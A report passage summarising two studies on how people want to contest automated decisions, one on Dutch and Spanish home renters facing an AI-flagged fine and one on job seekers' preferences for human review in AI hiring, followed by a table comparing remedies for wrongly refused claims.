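Two recent studies asked people what would make an automated decision acceptable or easier to contest. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. They chose seven people each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI.

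Each participant read a fictional letter in which their own city said it had found that they were letting their home illegally. The letter mentioned a possible fine of up to €21,750, gave them six weeks to object by phone, and disclosed that the city used AI to investigate. The researchers based the AI system on one that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use by January 2024. Amsterdam's system would have scored reports of illegal lets so that inspectors knew which to pursue. Participants then saw an information sheet on the system's purpose, its data and the features that had raised their score.

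Beyond an explanation, the participants wanted to talk to the officials and to outside advisers to make sense of the information. They also wanted support from the city and from other people in the same position, and they wanted to know who was responsible for the decision. All of this assumes the person has received a letter. The participants also owned or rented homes they could let to tourists, and they were contesting an accusation, so their wishes may differ from those of someone who has been waiting months for a benefit.

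*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) measured how much people care about each protection. The researchers recruited 1,919 American job seekers online and showed each of them eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features. For each pair, participants chose the system they would rather face. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system, averaged over all the other features.

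| Feature of the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a person decides, compared with AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a person decides among those who pass, compared with AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A person reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
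| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

Participants valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they had valued appeals only as a way to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value a right to appeal partly for its own sake, so that making a system more accurate doesn't replace it. The participants didn't know how often appeals succeeded, though, and no real job was at stake.

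The results also suggest that how much people like a design is a poor guide to how well it protects applicants. People liked a system in which AI screens applicants first almost as much as one in which a person makes every decision, with a gap of only three percentage points. But an applicant who fails the AI screen never reaches a person. Participants may have imagined themselves among those who pass. They cared least about the audit, the only extra safeguard listed that doesn't depend on a rejected applicant asking for something or acting on an explanation.

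### The designs compared

People who are passed over can lose time, the thing they needed, and the chance to learn that anything went wrong. They may also have to contest the decision. The table shows what each design does about these harms. The entries for designs that provide human attention apply only if the person reviewing the case spots the mistake.

| Design | Losing the thing itself | Waiting | Work of contesting | Never learning of the mistake | Works for someone who does nothing? |
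|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve unread claims after a deadline | Prevents it | Limits it to the deadline | Removes it | Does little harm | Yes |
| Send unread claims to a person after a deadline | Prevents it | Limits it, if there are enough staff | Removes it | Does little harm | Yes |
| Ask for the missing fact, and refuse if there is no reply | Prevents it for those who reply | Adds a little | Reduces it to one answer | Tells people what is missing | No |
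| Ask for the missing fact, and send the file to a person if there is no reply | Prevents it for those asked | Adds a little | Mostly removes it | Does little harm | Yes, if the office asks them |
| Refer upheld refusals automatically | Reverses about 3% | Continues | Removes the second appeal | No change | No, someone must make the first appeal |
| Continue payments during a dispute | Postpones it | Removes the hardship | No change | No change | No |
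| Read a random sample of unread files | Prevents it for the few in the sample | Shortens it for them | Removes it for them | The office learns how many it missed | Only if the sample includes them, or the office improves the system |
| Reserve places for a lottery | Prevents it for the few drawn | Shortens it for them | Removes it for them | No change for the rest | Only if drawn |
| Reserve places for walk-ins | Prevents it for some who come | Shortens it for them | Adds a trip or a call | No change | No |
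| Pay intermediaries who wait for clients | Prevents it for some clients | Varies | Moves much of it to the intermediary | No change | No |
| Pay intermediaries who seek people out | Prevents it for some of those found | Varies | Moves much of it to the intermediary | Tells those they reach | Yes, if they reach them |
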